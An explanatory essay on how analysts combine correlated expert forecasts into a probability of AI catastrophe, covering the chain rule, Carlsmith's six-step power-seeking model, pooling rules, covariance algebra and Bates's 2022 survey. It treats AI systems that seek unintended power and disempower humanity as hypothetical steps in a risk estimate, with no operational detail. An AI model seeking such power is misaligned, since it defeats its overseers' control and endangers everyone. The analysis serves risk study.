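# Correlated expert forecasts and the probability of catastrophe

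## How a catastrophe estimate is built from subquestions, and where correlation enters

Analysts cannot estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by counting past cases, so they often split the event into steps, ask experts how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the answers. When they ask a panel rather than a single expert, someone must also decide how to combine dozens of people's answers to several questions into one number.

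Whether to mix answers from different experts depends on correlation, roughly the tendency of two things to go up and down together. If an expert's answer to one step doesn't help predict the same expert's answer to the next, an analyst loses little by mixing. But if pessimists are pessimistic at every step, mixing removes a pattern that may matter. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gathered answers from 42 people in 2022. The average risk of an AI catastrophe is about 9.7% when an analyst mixes those answers across people and about 17.3% when each person's answers stay together.

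### The chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A happens. Its definition is P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), and the same move with a third event gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B)

This derivation does not assume that the events are independent. An imaginary town behind a levee has records for 100 winters. Severe storms came in 20 of them, and the levee broke in 10 of those 20 but in only 2 of the 80 calm winters, so storms and breaks are strongly related. Both happened in 10 of the 100 winters, and the chain rule gives the same result, 20/100 × 10/20 = 10%. The rule accounts for the relationship because its second factor is the share of stormy winters in which the levee broke, not the share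 of all winters.

Using the levee's overall failure rate, 12 winters in 100, as the second factor would give 20/100 × 12/100 = 2.4%, less than a quarter of the right answer. Multiplying overall rates works only when A and B are independent, meaning that P(B|A) equals P(B). Correlation between the steps is therefore a good objection to multiplying unconditional probabilities, but not, by itself, to multiplying a chain of conditional ones.

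### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain of this kind for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Carlsmith wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It examines existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, caused by AI systems that seek power their makers never meant them to have. The argument covers only what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would let them do. The deadline for every step is 2070.

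| Step | Probability, given all earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
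| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% in April 2021. He described his numbers as unstable and regarded the product as a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe by a route that skips one of the six steps. He would have added a percentage point or two for that. In a May 2022 note he put his estimate above 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps. Both estimates are historical and reflect one person's view.

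Carlsmith's appendix illustrates the effect of conditioning. He shortens the argument to three steps and drops the one about incentives. His probability for the step about the difficulty of building safe systems then falls from 40% to 35%. He explains that the shorter version no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them fewer dangerous systems would look worth deploying. The two figures imply a third. If the probability is 40% with strong incentives, and those have an 80% chance, then it must be about 15% without them for the total to be 35%. He offers all his numbers as rough, so the 15% is rougher still. The 40% already reflects the dependence between incentives and difficulty, so multiplying the six figures in the long version takes account of it.

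The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is exact, but the probabilities are people's estimates, and they account for correlation between the steps only if the person answering has really imagined the earlier steps coming true. Carlsmith lists this among the hazards of the method. Updating on earlier premises is hard to do in the imagination, so people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

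### One row per expert, one column per step

The table below compares three experts' estimates using Carlsmith's three-step version. The first row shows his own figures, and the other two show invented figures for a worried expert and a relaxed one.

| Expert | APS systems become feasible | Safe ones are much harder to build | They disempower humanity, catastrophically | Whole-chain product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
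| Carlsmith | 65% | 35% | 20% | 4.6% |
| Worried expert (invented) | 90% | 80% | 60% | 43.2% |
| Relaxed expert (invented) | 40% | 10% | 5% | 0.2% |

Multiplying the numbers in a row gives that expert's whole-chain product. An analyst can also take each factor from a randomly chosen row. For example, the worried expert's 90%, the relaxed expert's 10% and Carlsmith's 20% give a product of 1.8%. This recombined estimate may match nobody's opinion. The marginal distribution for a step is the spread of the panel's answers in that column. The joint distribution is the spread of answers to all the steps, with each expert's answers kept together. Shuffling each column separately changes the joint distribution but leaves every marginal distribution the same.

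Open Philanthropy asked several researchers to review Carlsmith's report and supply their own figures. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, an article from a project on modelling the risks of transformative AI, loads their answers into an interactive model. The median of the reviewers' implied probabilities of catastrophe is 9.15%, but the individual figures vary dramatically. Some answers are missing because a few reviewers were reluctant to accept the six-step split at all. The article also notes that one expert in this field may well say 15% where another says 80%, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists forecasting rain.

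### Four things called correlation

People use the word for at least four different relations in such a table, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Correlation between the events comes from how the world works. Strong incentives to build a technology make it more likely that somebody deploys a bad version of it, just as storms make levee breaks more likely. Comparing rows or columns won't reveal this kind of correlation, because it is already included in each cell, which gives the probability of a step given the earlier ones. The chain rule accounts for it completely, as long as the answers really are conditional probabilities.

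Between-question correlation is the tendency of an expert who answers high on one step to answer high on others. In the invented table it is extreme, since the worried expert is highest in every column and the relaxed expert lowest. It has no necessary connection with the events. Ask a panel of engineers whether two unrelated rockets will launch on time, and the gloomier engineers may give low figures for both, though neither launch affects the other. The chain rule does not touch this kind, because it governs the probabilities of one person (or of one consistent set of beliefs) and is silent about how several people's beliefs line up. For a single row the question does not even arise: the row's product is right by that expert's own lights, however the other rows look. It arises once somebody combines rows. The interactive model just described fits a separate distribution to each column of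 reviewers' answers and then treats the columns as independent, although its makers write that the covariances are probably not zero "for numerous reasons". (Covariance is the usual measure of how far two quantities move together.)

Between-expert correlation is the tendency of different experts to err in the same direction on the same question. Experts read the same papers and talk to one another, and some of them chose the field because it worried them. Carlsmith writes that the people he talks to most about these issues are heavily selected for being concerned about them, as he is, and that he expects this to colour his thinking in ways that are hard to correct. The chain rule doesn't help with this either, and neither does the table, because it records only people's answers and not how far each is from the truth. Ten similar figures may come from ten people who each found good evidence,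 or from ten who trusted the same bad forecast. Experts who disagree widely can still share an error, since their estimates can be scattered around a point that is too high. This correlation reduces how much information the rows contain, so forty experts may provide only as much as a far smaller number of independent ones.

The remaining kind of correlation can arise within one person's estimates. A forecaster who gives one step a 40% chance may think the right figure could be anywhere from 15% to 70%, and may be just as unsure about the next step because both depend on the same unresolved question. Engineers who build risk models call this state-of-knowledge correlation. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be dangerous, in which case each of two steps has a 90% chance, or safe, in which case each has a 10% chance, and that the steps are independent within each world.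 The forecaster should then give each step a 50% chance, but the probability of both is half of 81% plus half of 1%, which is 41%, rather than the 25% obtained by multiplying 50% by 50%.

The chain rule handles this case if the forecaster updates. Once the first step has happened, the dangerous world is nine times as likely as the safe one, so the correct conditional probability for the second step is 82%, and 50% × 82% is 41% again. A forecaster who repeats 50% for the second step makes the mistake that worried Carlsmith. An analyst can make the same mistake by putting a range around each of the forecaster's inputs and sampling from each range separately. Carlsmith tried something close to this. His low-end and high-end figures for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Sampling from distributions narrowed that range, but he warned that the sampling failed to capture some kinds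 of correlation.

In practice, one person's uncertainty and a panel's disagreement get mixed together. The interactive model lets a user apply the spread among the reviewers to a single person's estimates, which treats disagreement between experts as a measure of how unsure each of them should be. That may be a reasonable guess, but two people can disagree while each is quite certain, or give the same number while both are very unsure.

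### Turning several probabilities into one

Pooling means combining several experts' probabilities for the same event into a single probability. Three rules are common. The arithmetic mean adds the n probabilities and divides by n. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the nth root. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p into odds, p/(1−p), takes the geometric mean of those odds, and converts the result o back into a probability, o/(1+o). This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

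In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one expert gives an event a 10% probability and another gives it 1%, which correspond to odds of 1:9 and 1:99. They must therefore give probabilities of 90% and 99% that the event won't happen.

| Pooling rule | Event happens | Event does not happen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.50% | 94.50% | 100% |
| Geometric mean | 3.16% | 94.39% | 97.55% |
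| Geometric mean of odds | 3.24% | 96.76% | 100% |

The plain geometric means of the probabilities that an event will and won't happen don't sum to 100%, because the geometric mean treats probabilities near 0 differently from those near 1. *Aggregating forecasts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, prefers the geometric mean of odds for this reason. Rescaling the two means to sum to 100% also fixes the problem, and for a yes-or-no question it gives the same result as the geometric mean of odds. The remaining choice is between the arithmetic mean, 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds, 3.2%, and which of them suits a catastrophe estimate is disputed. The arithmetic mean stays close to half the higher estimate however small the lower one becomes, whereas a single very low estimate can pull the geometric mean far down.

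An analyst can average each column and then multiply the averages, or multiply across each row and then average the products. These two methods can give different results, which leads to three positions on how to treat the table.

- Recombine the answers: draw each step's probability from a randomly chosen expert, as if the panel consisted of idealised independent experts whose answers have the same spread at every step but are unrelated from one step to the next.
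- Keep each expert's answers together: multiply along every row first, and pool only the finished products.
- Model the correlation: estimate how strongly the answers to different steps move together, and build that dependence into the calculation, for instance with a copula, a function that joins separate marginal distributions into one joint distribution.

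## What correlation does to a product of probabilities

Recombining the answers, keeping them together and modelling the correlation can all start from the same columns of numbers, but they pair the numbers across columns differently. The effect of the pairing follows from algebra that holds for any panel.

### The covariance identity

Suppose each expert on a panel gives a probability for two steps. Pick one expert at random and call that person's answers p₁ and p₂. E[p₁] then stands for the average of the first column, and E[p₁p₂] for the average of the experts' whole-chain products. To get the covariance, take each expert's distance from the first column's average, multiply it by the same expert's distance from the second column's average, and average the results over the panel:

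Cov(p₁, p₂) = E[(p₁ − E[p₁]) × (p₂ − E[p₂])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[p₁p₂] − E[p₁]E[p₂] − E[p₁]E[p₂] + E[p₁]E[p₂]. The last two terms cancel, and rearranging what remains gives

E[p₁p₂] = E[p₁] × E[p₂] + Cov(p₁, p₂)

The left side is the mean estimate when each expert's answers stay together. The first term on the right is the mean recombined estimate, because two answers from separately chosen experts have no covariance. So the covariance is the entire difference between the two means. (The survey's 9.7% and 17.3% are two means of this kind, though missing answers may explain some of the gap between them.)

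For example, a worried expert gives 80% and 70% for two steps, and a relaxed one gives 20% and 30%. The answers for each step average 50%, so recombining them across experts gives a mean of 25%. The experts' own products are 56% and 6%, which average 31%. The 6-point difference arises because the worried expert is above average on both steps, by 30 and 20 points, and the relaxed expert is below average by the same amounts. For each expert, the two deviations multiply to 0.06.

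Dividing the covariance by the two columns' standard deviations, s₁ and s₂, gives the ordinary correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1. With m₁ and m₂ for the column averages, the ratio of the two means is

E[p₁p₂] / (m₁m₂) = 1 + r × (s₁/m₁) × (s₂/m₂)

The same correlation can have a trivial effect in one table and an important one in another. Suppose two columns of expert answers have a correlation of 0.2, and each has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If both columns average 50%, multiplying each expert's answers before averaging, rather than multiplying the column averages, raises the result from 25% to 25.2%, an increase of less than 1%. If both average 10%, it raises the result from 1% to 1.2%, an increase of a fifth. The effect depends on the spread relative to the average, and experts' answers about unlikely steps tend to have a large relative spread.

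Engineers use the same identity for events. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, applies it to two events with probabilities of 29% and 22%. If the events are independent, the probability that both happen is 6.4%. A correlation of 0.2 raises that to 10.1%.

The results about events also apply to panels of experts. Suppose we pick an expert at random and toss two coins whose probabilities of heads are that expert's two answers. The tosses are independent for any given expert but correlated over the whole procedure, because heads on the first toss makes it more likely that the chosen expert is a pessimist, which makes heads on the second more likely too. The covariance between the tosses equals the covariance between the experts' answers.

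### Three steps and more

With a third step, write each answer as its column's average m plus a deviation d. Multiplying out and averaging gives

E[p₁p₂p₃] = m₁m₂m₃ + m₁Cov(p₂, p₃) + m₂Cov(p₁, p₃) + m₃Cov(p₁, p₂) + E[d₁d₂d₃]

For a longer chain, an analyst can apply the two-step identity over and over. If Qₖ is an expert's running product after k steps, then

E[Qₖ] = E[Qₖ₋₁] × E[pₖ] + Cov(Qₖ₋₁, pₖ)

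Each new step adds a covariance with every earlier step. Two steps form one pair, three steps form three pairs, and six steps form fifteen. A correlation too weak to notice between any two steps can therefore still matter over a whole chain.

The term E[d₁d₂d₃] covers something that pairs of columns miss. The four invented experts below show it on its own.

| Expert | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole-chain product |
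|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 72.9% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.9% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.9% |

Any two of these columns have zero correlation. Half the experts who say 90% on step 1 say 90% on step 2, and so do half of those who say 10% on step 1. Yet the experts' products average 18.9%, while the column averages multiply to 12.5%. A table of pairwise correlations would not show this difference.

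Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence, and Ferson and colleagues list confusing the two as a common mistake in risk analysis. They take two quantities, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25, and pair them in ten patterns that all have a correlation of about zero. Depending on the pattern, the chance that the sum falls below about 14 ranges from zero to almost 30%. The covariance is all an analyst needs for the mean of a two-step product, but it may not be enough for a longer chain or for anything other than the mean.

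### How large the effect is

We can derive a rough formula by assuming that each answer is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Let ln pᵢ, the natural logarithm of the answer to step i, have mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The logarithm of the product is the sum of these logarithms. If they are jointly normal, the sum is also normal, with mean equal to the sum of the μᵢ and variance equal to the sum of the σᵢ² plus twice the sum of the pairwise covariances.

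A lognormal quantity whose logarithm has mean μ and variance σ² has an average of exp(μ + σ²/2). Putting in the mean and variance of the sum gives

E[p₁ × … × pₖ] = E[p₁] × … × E[pₖ] × exp(sum of the pairwise covariances of ln p)

The last factor is the mean with each expert's answers kept together, divided by the mean with answers recombined across experts. If all k steps have the same standard deviation σ and every pair of steps has the same correlation ρ, the exponent is k(k−1)/2 × ρσ². With six steps, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.2, the exponent is 15 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the factor is exp(0.75), about 2.1.

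A standard deviation of 0.5 in ln p is not extreme. If the median answer to a step is 40%, about two-thirds of the answers lie between 24% and 66%. The median product of six such steps is about 0.41%, with or without correlation. The mean product is 0.87% without correlation and 1.84% with a correlation of 0.2. Correlation raises the mean because it spreads the products out on a logarithmic scale, which raises the high products by more than it lowers the low ones. About two-thirds of the products fall between 0.12% and 1.4% without correlation, and between 0.07% and 2.3% with it.

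The table gives the factor for six steps at other values.

| Standard deviation of ln p | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 20 | 1,808 |

The figure of 1,808 is nonsense, because if the median answer to each step is 40%, it implies a mean probability of catastrophe of nearly 15,000%. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so the approximation fails when it puts much weight above 1, the highest possible probability. Even in the moderate case, it puts about 3% of the answers to each step above 1. With a median of 80% and the same standard deviation, it would put a third of them there.

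Checking how often the final product exceeds 1 isn't a sufficient test either. In the moderate case, fewer than one product in a thousand exceeds 1, but those few supply about 7% of the mean. The formula helps in judging whether a correlation could matter, and it shows that the exponent grows with the square of the spread and almost with the square of the number of steps. For an estimate, an analyst would do better to use the answers themselves or a distribution that stays between 0 and 1, such as one in which the log odds follow a bell curve. That distribution's mean has no closed formula, so the analyst would have to compute it numerically.

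### Aida and Bjorn

A commenter on Bates's essay proposed an extreme case in which Aida gives each of six steps a 10% chance and Bjorn gives each of them 99%. Aida's product is one in a million, and Bjorn's is 94.1%. Averaging the two products, which keeps each person's answers together, gives 47.1%.

Recombining gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways to choose who answers each step. The product depends only on how many of the answers are Bjorn's.

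| Answers from Bjorn | Number of combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.96% |
| 5 | 6 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 1 | 94.1% |

The product is below 1% in 57 of the 64 combinations. The mean is 2.6%, which matches the shortcut of raising the column average, 54.5%, to the sixth power. More than half of that mean comes from the one combination in which Bjorn answers every question.

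With answers kept together, the two odds are about 0.000001 and 16.1. Their geometric mean is 0.0040, which corresponds to a probability of 0.40%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds over all 64 combinations gives −6.88, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.10%.

| Pooling rule | Answers kept together | Answers recombined |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 47.1% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean | 0.097% | 0.097% |
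| Geometric mean of odds | 0.40% | 0.10% |

The commenter compared 47% with 0.4% and attributed the lower figure to taking a geometric mean or splitting the problem into steps. But both numbers come from the column in which each person's answers stay together, so the gap between them, a factor of about 118, comes entirely from the pooling rule. Recombining answers across people is a separate decision, which divides the arithmetic mean by 18 and the geometric mean of odds by about 4. An argument about one decision doesn't settle the other, although critics and defenders of a low estimate can easily confuse the two.

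The factor of 18 depends on the number of steps. With two steps, the mean would be 49.5% if each expert's estimates were kept together and 29.7% if they were recombined. With three, the means would be 48.6% and 16.2%. Each extra step cuts the recombined mean by 45.5% but barely lowers the other, because Bjorn's product shrinks by only 1% a step and Aida's is already too small to affect the mean much.

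The lognormal formula also fails completely in this case. Aida's and Bjorn's answers have a standard deviation of 1.15 in ln p and a correlation of 1, and for these values the formula gives a factor of about 360 million.

### Why the geometric mean ignores correlation

The middle row of the table has the same figure twice, and this is no accident of the example. Suppose n experts each answer all k steps, and nobody answers zero, which has no logarithm. The logarithm of the geometric mean of their products is

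(1/n) × Σ ln(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) = (1/n) × Σ (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

where Σ adds over the experts. The logarithm has turned each product into a sum, and the order of adding makes no difference to a sum. The right side is therefore the average of ln p₁ over the panel, plus the average of ln p₂, and so on to ln pₖ. Converting back from logarithms shows that the geometric mean of the products equals the product of the columns' geometric means.

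That result doesn't depend on who gave which answer, because shuffling a column leaves its geometric mean unchanged. The result is also the same for the full set of recombinations, because each answer in a column appears equally often there. For Aida and Bjorn, every column has a geometric mean of √(0.10 × 0.99), or 31.5%, and 31.5% to the sixth power is 0.097%.

The proof assumes that every expert gives a probability for every step. Suppose three experts are asked about two steps. The first answers 80% for both, the second answers 20% for both, and the third answers 5% for the first step and skips the second. Only the first two experts' answers can be multiplied across the steps, giving 64% and 4%, with a geometric mean of 16%. An analyst who instead takes the geometric mean for each step before multiplying can also use the third expert's 5%. The geometric means are then 20% for the first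 step and 40% for the second, which multiply to 8%. The second estimate is half the first because it includes the sceptical third expert, not because of any correlation.

The geometric mean of odds lacks this invariance because its logarithm has an extra term. If P is a whole-chain product, its log odds are

ln P − ln(1 − P)

The pairing affects the average of −ln(1 − P) but not the average of ln P. Since −ln(1 − P) equals P + P²/2 + P³/3 and so on, its average includes the arithmetic mean of the products, which correlation changes. This term becomes large only when a product approaches 1. When every product is small, the term is tiny, and the geometric mean of odds stays close to the plain geometric mean.

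Bjorn's product is near certainty, at 94.1%, so its extra term, −ln(1 − P), is 2.84. Averaging that with Aida's near-zero figure gives 1.42, which multiplies the pooled odds by about 4.1. After the estimates are recombined, only one combination in 64 is near certainty, and the extra term averages just 0.06.

If Bjorn had said 90% at each step instead of 99%, his product would be 53%. The geometric mean of odds would then be 0.106% with each expert's answers kept together and 0.074% with answers recombined across experts, a much narrower gap than before. The arithmetic means would still differ by a factor of 17, at 26.6% and 1.6%. So correlation matters a lot when an analyst averages probabilities, but little when they average log odds, unless a panelist is nearly certain of catastrophe.

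### The most that correlation can do

For a given set of answers, the mean product is highest when one person gives the highest answer in every column, another gives the second-highest in every column, and so on. This maximum can be calculated by sorting each column from highest to lowest, multiplying across each row, and averaging the products.

For two columns, this follows from the rearrangement inequality. Suppose x₁ is larger than x₂ but is paired with y₁, which is smaller than y₂. Swapping the two y values raises the sum of the products by (x₁ − x₂)(y₂ − y₁), which is positive. Any swap of this kind raises the total, so the total is highest when both columns are in the same order.

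The argument extends to any number of columns because probabilities are never negative. Suppose one row has the higher answer on some steps and a second row has the higher answer on the others. Multiplying the answers within each group of steps gives each row two numbers, and the first row is higher on one and lower on the other. Swapping one pair so that both higher numbers share a row cannot reduce the total. Repeating this for every pair of rows eventually sorts all the columns.

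In the earlier table of Carlsmith and two invented experts, every column ranks the experts in the same order, so the mean of the three whole-chain products, 16.0%, is the highest that any pairing of the numbers allows. Recombining gives 7.7%, and the pairing with the lowest mean gives 3.4%. The same nine numbers can therefore produce a mean as low as 3.4% or as high as 16.0%, depending only on which expert gave which number.

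Finding the lowest pairing is harder. An analyst can sort two columns in opposite orders, but three columns cannot all be in opposite orders to one another. This table is small enough that the analyst can check all 36 possible pairings.

Ferson and colleagues call the sorted arrangement perfect dependence. They note that it gives the largest correlation the marginal distributions allow, which can be less than 1. In their example, the correlation between two events with probabilities of 29% and 22% cannot exceed 0.83. An analyst who wants a worst case should therefore sort the columns rather than put a correlation of 1 into a formula. Sorting also works on published answers that don't record which expert gave each answer.

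A product of probabilities is never larger than any of its factors, so the mean product also can't exceed the smallest column average. In the three-expert table this limit is 28.3%, well above the sorted maximum, but it can be found without sorting. It follows that if every expert gives the same step a low probability, the mean product must be low.

### When any one of several catastrophes is enough

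This applies to a chain in which every step must happen. If there are several separate catastrophes, positive correlation lowers the mean probability that at least one of them happens.

Suppose an expert gives two risks probabilities a and b and regards them as independent. The expert's probability of escaping both is (1 − a)(1 − b), so the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Subtracting both answers from 1 reverses two signs and leaves the covariance unchanged. Averaged over the panel, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

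1 − (1 − E[a]) × (1 − E[b]) − Cov(a, b)

When a catastrophe requires a chain of events, an analyst adds the covariance between experts' estimates to the probability of catastrophe. When either of two risks is enough to cause one, the analyst subtracts the covariance, because people survive only if they escape both risks, and experts who are optimistic about both raise the average chance of that.

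Suppose Aida gives each of two separate risks a 10% probability and Bjorn gives each 99%. Aida's probability that at least one occurs is then 19%, and Bjorn's is 99.99%. The mean is 59.5% if each expert's estimates are kept together, but 1 − 0.455², or 79.3%, if estimates are recombined across experts, where 0.455 is the mean probability of avoiding each risk. The same covariance that raised their two-step chain from 29.7% to 49.5% lowers the probability of at least one risk by 19.8 points. With six risks, the means would be 73.4% together and 99.1% recombined.

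The geometric mean's invariance moves as well. It now holds for the probability of escaping everything, because that is the quantity formed by multiplication.

The two events in the Sandia report show the reversal across the full range of dependence.

| Dependence between events of 29% and 22% | Both happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| As positive as possible | 22% | 29% |
| Independent | 6.4% | 44.6% |
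| As negative as possible | 0% | 51% |

Ferson and colleagues also analyze a system that combines both structures. A pressure tank ruptures if the tank fails, if a relay fails, or if a pressure switch fails together with at least one of three other parts. Each part's failure probability is between 5 in a million and 1 in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of a rupture is about 3.5 in 100,000 each time the system operates, and nearly all of it comes from the tank and the relay. Failure of the pressure switch together with another part adds less than 2 in 100 million.

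They then drop any assumption about how the pressure switch's failure relates to failures of the other three parts. The chance of a rupture could now be as high as 13.5 in 100,000, because the double failure could be as likely as a switch failure. When the probabilities are small, dependence can make two events many thousands of times more likely to happen together. It has far less effect on the chance that at least one of them happens. If two failures each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance of at least one is between 1 and 2 in 10,000 whatever the dependence.

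An account of catastrophe may include both steps that must all happen and alternative routes. Carlsmith's six steps form a chain, and he would have added a percentage point or two for routes that skip a step. Correlation between the steps of one route raises the mean probability of catastrophe, while correlation between routes lowers it. Suppose Aida and Bjorn consider two separate routes, each with two steps, and again answer 10% and 99% to every question. The mean is 51.0% if each person's answers are kept together and 50.6% if all the answers are recombined. The two effects almost exactly cancel, even though the answers are perfectly correlated.

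## The case for recombining answers as if experts were independent

The practice of recombining experts' answers came to AI from an argument about the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the vast number of places where intelligent life might arise and the lack of any sign of it. Discussions of the paradox often start from the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, as a product of seven factors. The factors are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per system, the fractions that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the number of years such a civilisation lasts.

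### The Fermi paradox

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) attributed the paradox to the habit of using a single number for each factor. In their toy example, the probability of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine uncorrelated factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a probability of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it holds none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

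Drawing each factor at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time. The mean is still 100 civilisations, because the means of independent factors multiply, but half the draws give fewer than about nine. A minority of very high draws raises the mean to 100.

For the real equation, they gathered dozens of published estimates of N, which run from 0.0003 to 100 million, and split them into their factors. They then built new estimates, which they call synthetic point estimates, by drawing each factor at random from its published values and multiplying. They did this because the results suggest how far outside the existing range a new estimate might fall.

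Nearly two-thirds of the published estimates exceed 100, and anyone who accepted one of those would think an empty galaxy almost impossible. The recombined estimates have a median of 100 and a mean of 53 million, but 30% of them are below 1, and the low tail spans more than 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). To check whether a few outliers produced the 30%, Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly redrew the data at random from the original list and recalculated the result. The resulting bootstrap interval ran from 27% to 52%.

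They discuss dependence only briefly. In a footnote, they write that they treat the equation's factors as uncorrelated, and that these factors were supposed to stand for independent groups of causes. They acknowledge work by Häggström and Verendel showing that enough correlation would affect a related argument. They also tested two ways correlation could arise, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found a modest effect in both cases.

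Those correlations between events in nature are separate from any tendency of one author to estimate every factor generously. Sandberg and colleagues note that published values of N seem to depend heavily on their authors' optimism or pessimism. Drawing each factor separately breaks up any such pattern.

Their conclusion about aliens holds without the shuffling, though. When they replaced the published figures with their own judgement of how uncertain each factor is, the chance that N is below 1 rose to 52%. The fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, which they treated as uncertain by 200 orders of magnitude, was enough to drive this result by itself. With every other factor fixed at its most optimistic published value, the chance was still 41%. Correlation needs at least two uncertain factors, so it could hardly matter there. No step in the AI survey dominates nearly as much.

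### The 2022 survey

Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, applied the method to AI in 2022 for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The fund wanted to know the probability that out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence) would cause a catastrophe, given that somebody invents AGI. Its own estimate was 15%, and it said an estimate below 3% would significantly change its direction.

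The essay later won one of the $25,000 third prizes in a contest with 135 submissions (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Schukraft notes that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, so we can't infer from the prize what they thought of the independence assumption.

Bates adapted Carlsmith's steps to the fund's question. He dropped the 2070 deadline and the step about whether the systems become feasible, and added a step to separate accidents from deliberate misuse. The 42 respondents were readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten, and 14 of them described themselves as full or marginal experts. The averages below are geometric means of odds.

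| Step, given all earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| 2. Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| 3. Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| 4. The AGI meets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
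| 5. Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average of direct estimates of the whole | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The direct estimates are somewhat higher than the products, but Bates considered them close enough to show that people's answers were consistent. He attributed almost all of the difference between the experts and the full panel to step 5, whether people could contain a misbehaving AGI, but about two-fifths of the gap, measured in ratios, comes from the other steps. Replacing the full panel's figure for step 5 with the experts' 75.9% raises the panel's product from 18.7% to 24.9%.

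He acknowledged faults in the design. Some respondents understood "alignment" differently from others. He had not said whether to assume that no other disaster would happen first, so only some respondents did, and he thought this made the answers slightly too high on average. Respondents also couldn't enter a range, and several told him that a single number misrepresented their views.

He also changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, because certainty has no finite odds. He left all other answers unchanged, so someone who wrote 0.1% counts as ten times more sceptical than someone who wrote 0%. This barely affects an arithmetic mean but can matter for a geometric one.

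### What 5,000 draws gave

Bates made 5,000 recombined estimates from the survey. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, his headline figure, and their arithmetic mean was about 9.65%. About 38% of the estimates fell in his lowest band of risk and about 13% more were below 3%, so roughly half were under the fund's threshold. Around 5% of the estimates were 50% or higher.

He explains the skew with a chain of six 60% answers, which multiply to about 5%. If the fifth answer is 10% instead, the product of the first five is 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% can't raise it. High and low answers don't cancel out, because a factor can't be more than 1 but can be arbitrarily small.

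This is correct, but it isn't an argument for recombining. A very low answer lowers the product whether the other answers come from the same expert or from different ones, and products of uncertain probabilities tend to be skewed in both cases. Recombining affects how many products contain a low answer and how often several low answers fall in the same product.

Bates prefers the distribution to any average, and treats each draw as a world we might live in. On that view, the risk in our world is more likely than not below 3%. To find out which questions would best help us tell which kind of world we live in, he sorted the draws into safe worlds, with a risk under 3%, and dangerous ones, with a risk over 35%, and compared the answers that produced them. The answers about incentives looked almost the same in both groups. Estimates of 20% or less for the difficulty of alignment were common in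 the safe worlds and very rare in the dangerous ones. The most informative steps were deliberate misuse and containment, and he recommended that funders support more research into containment.

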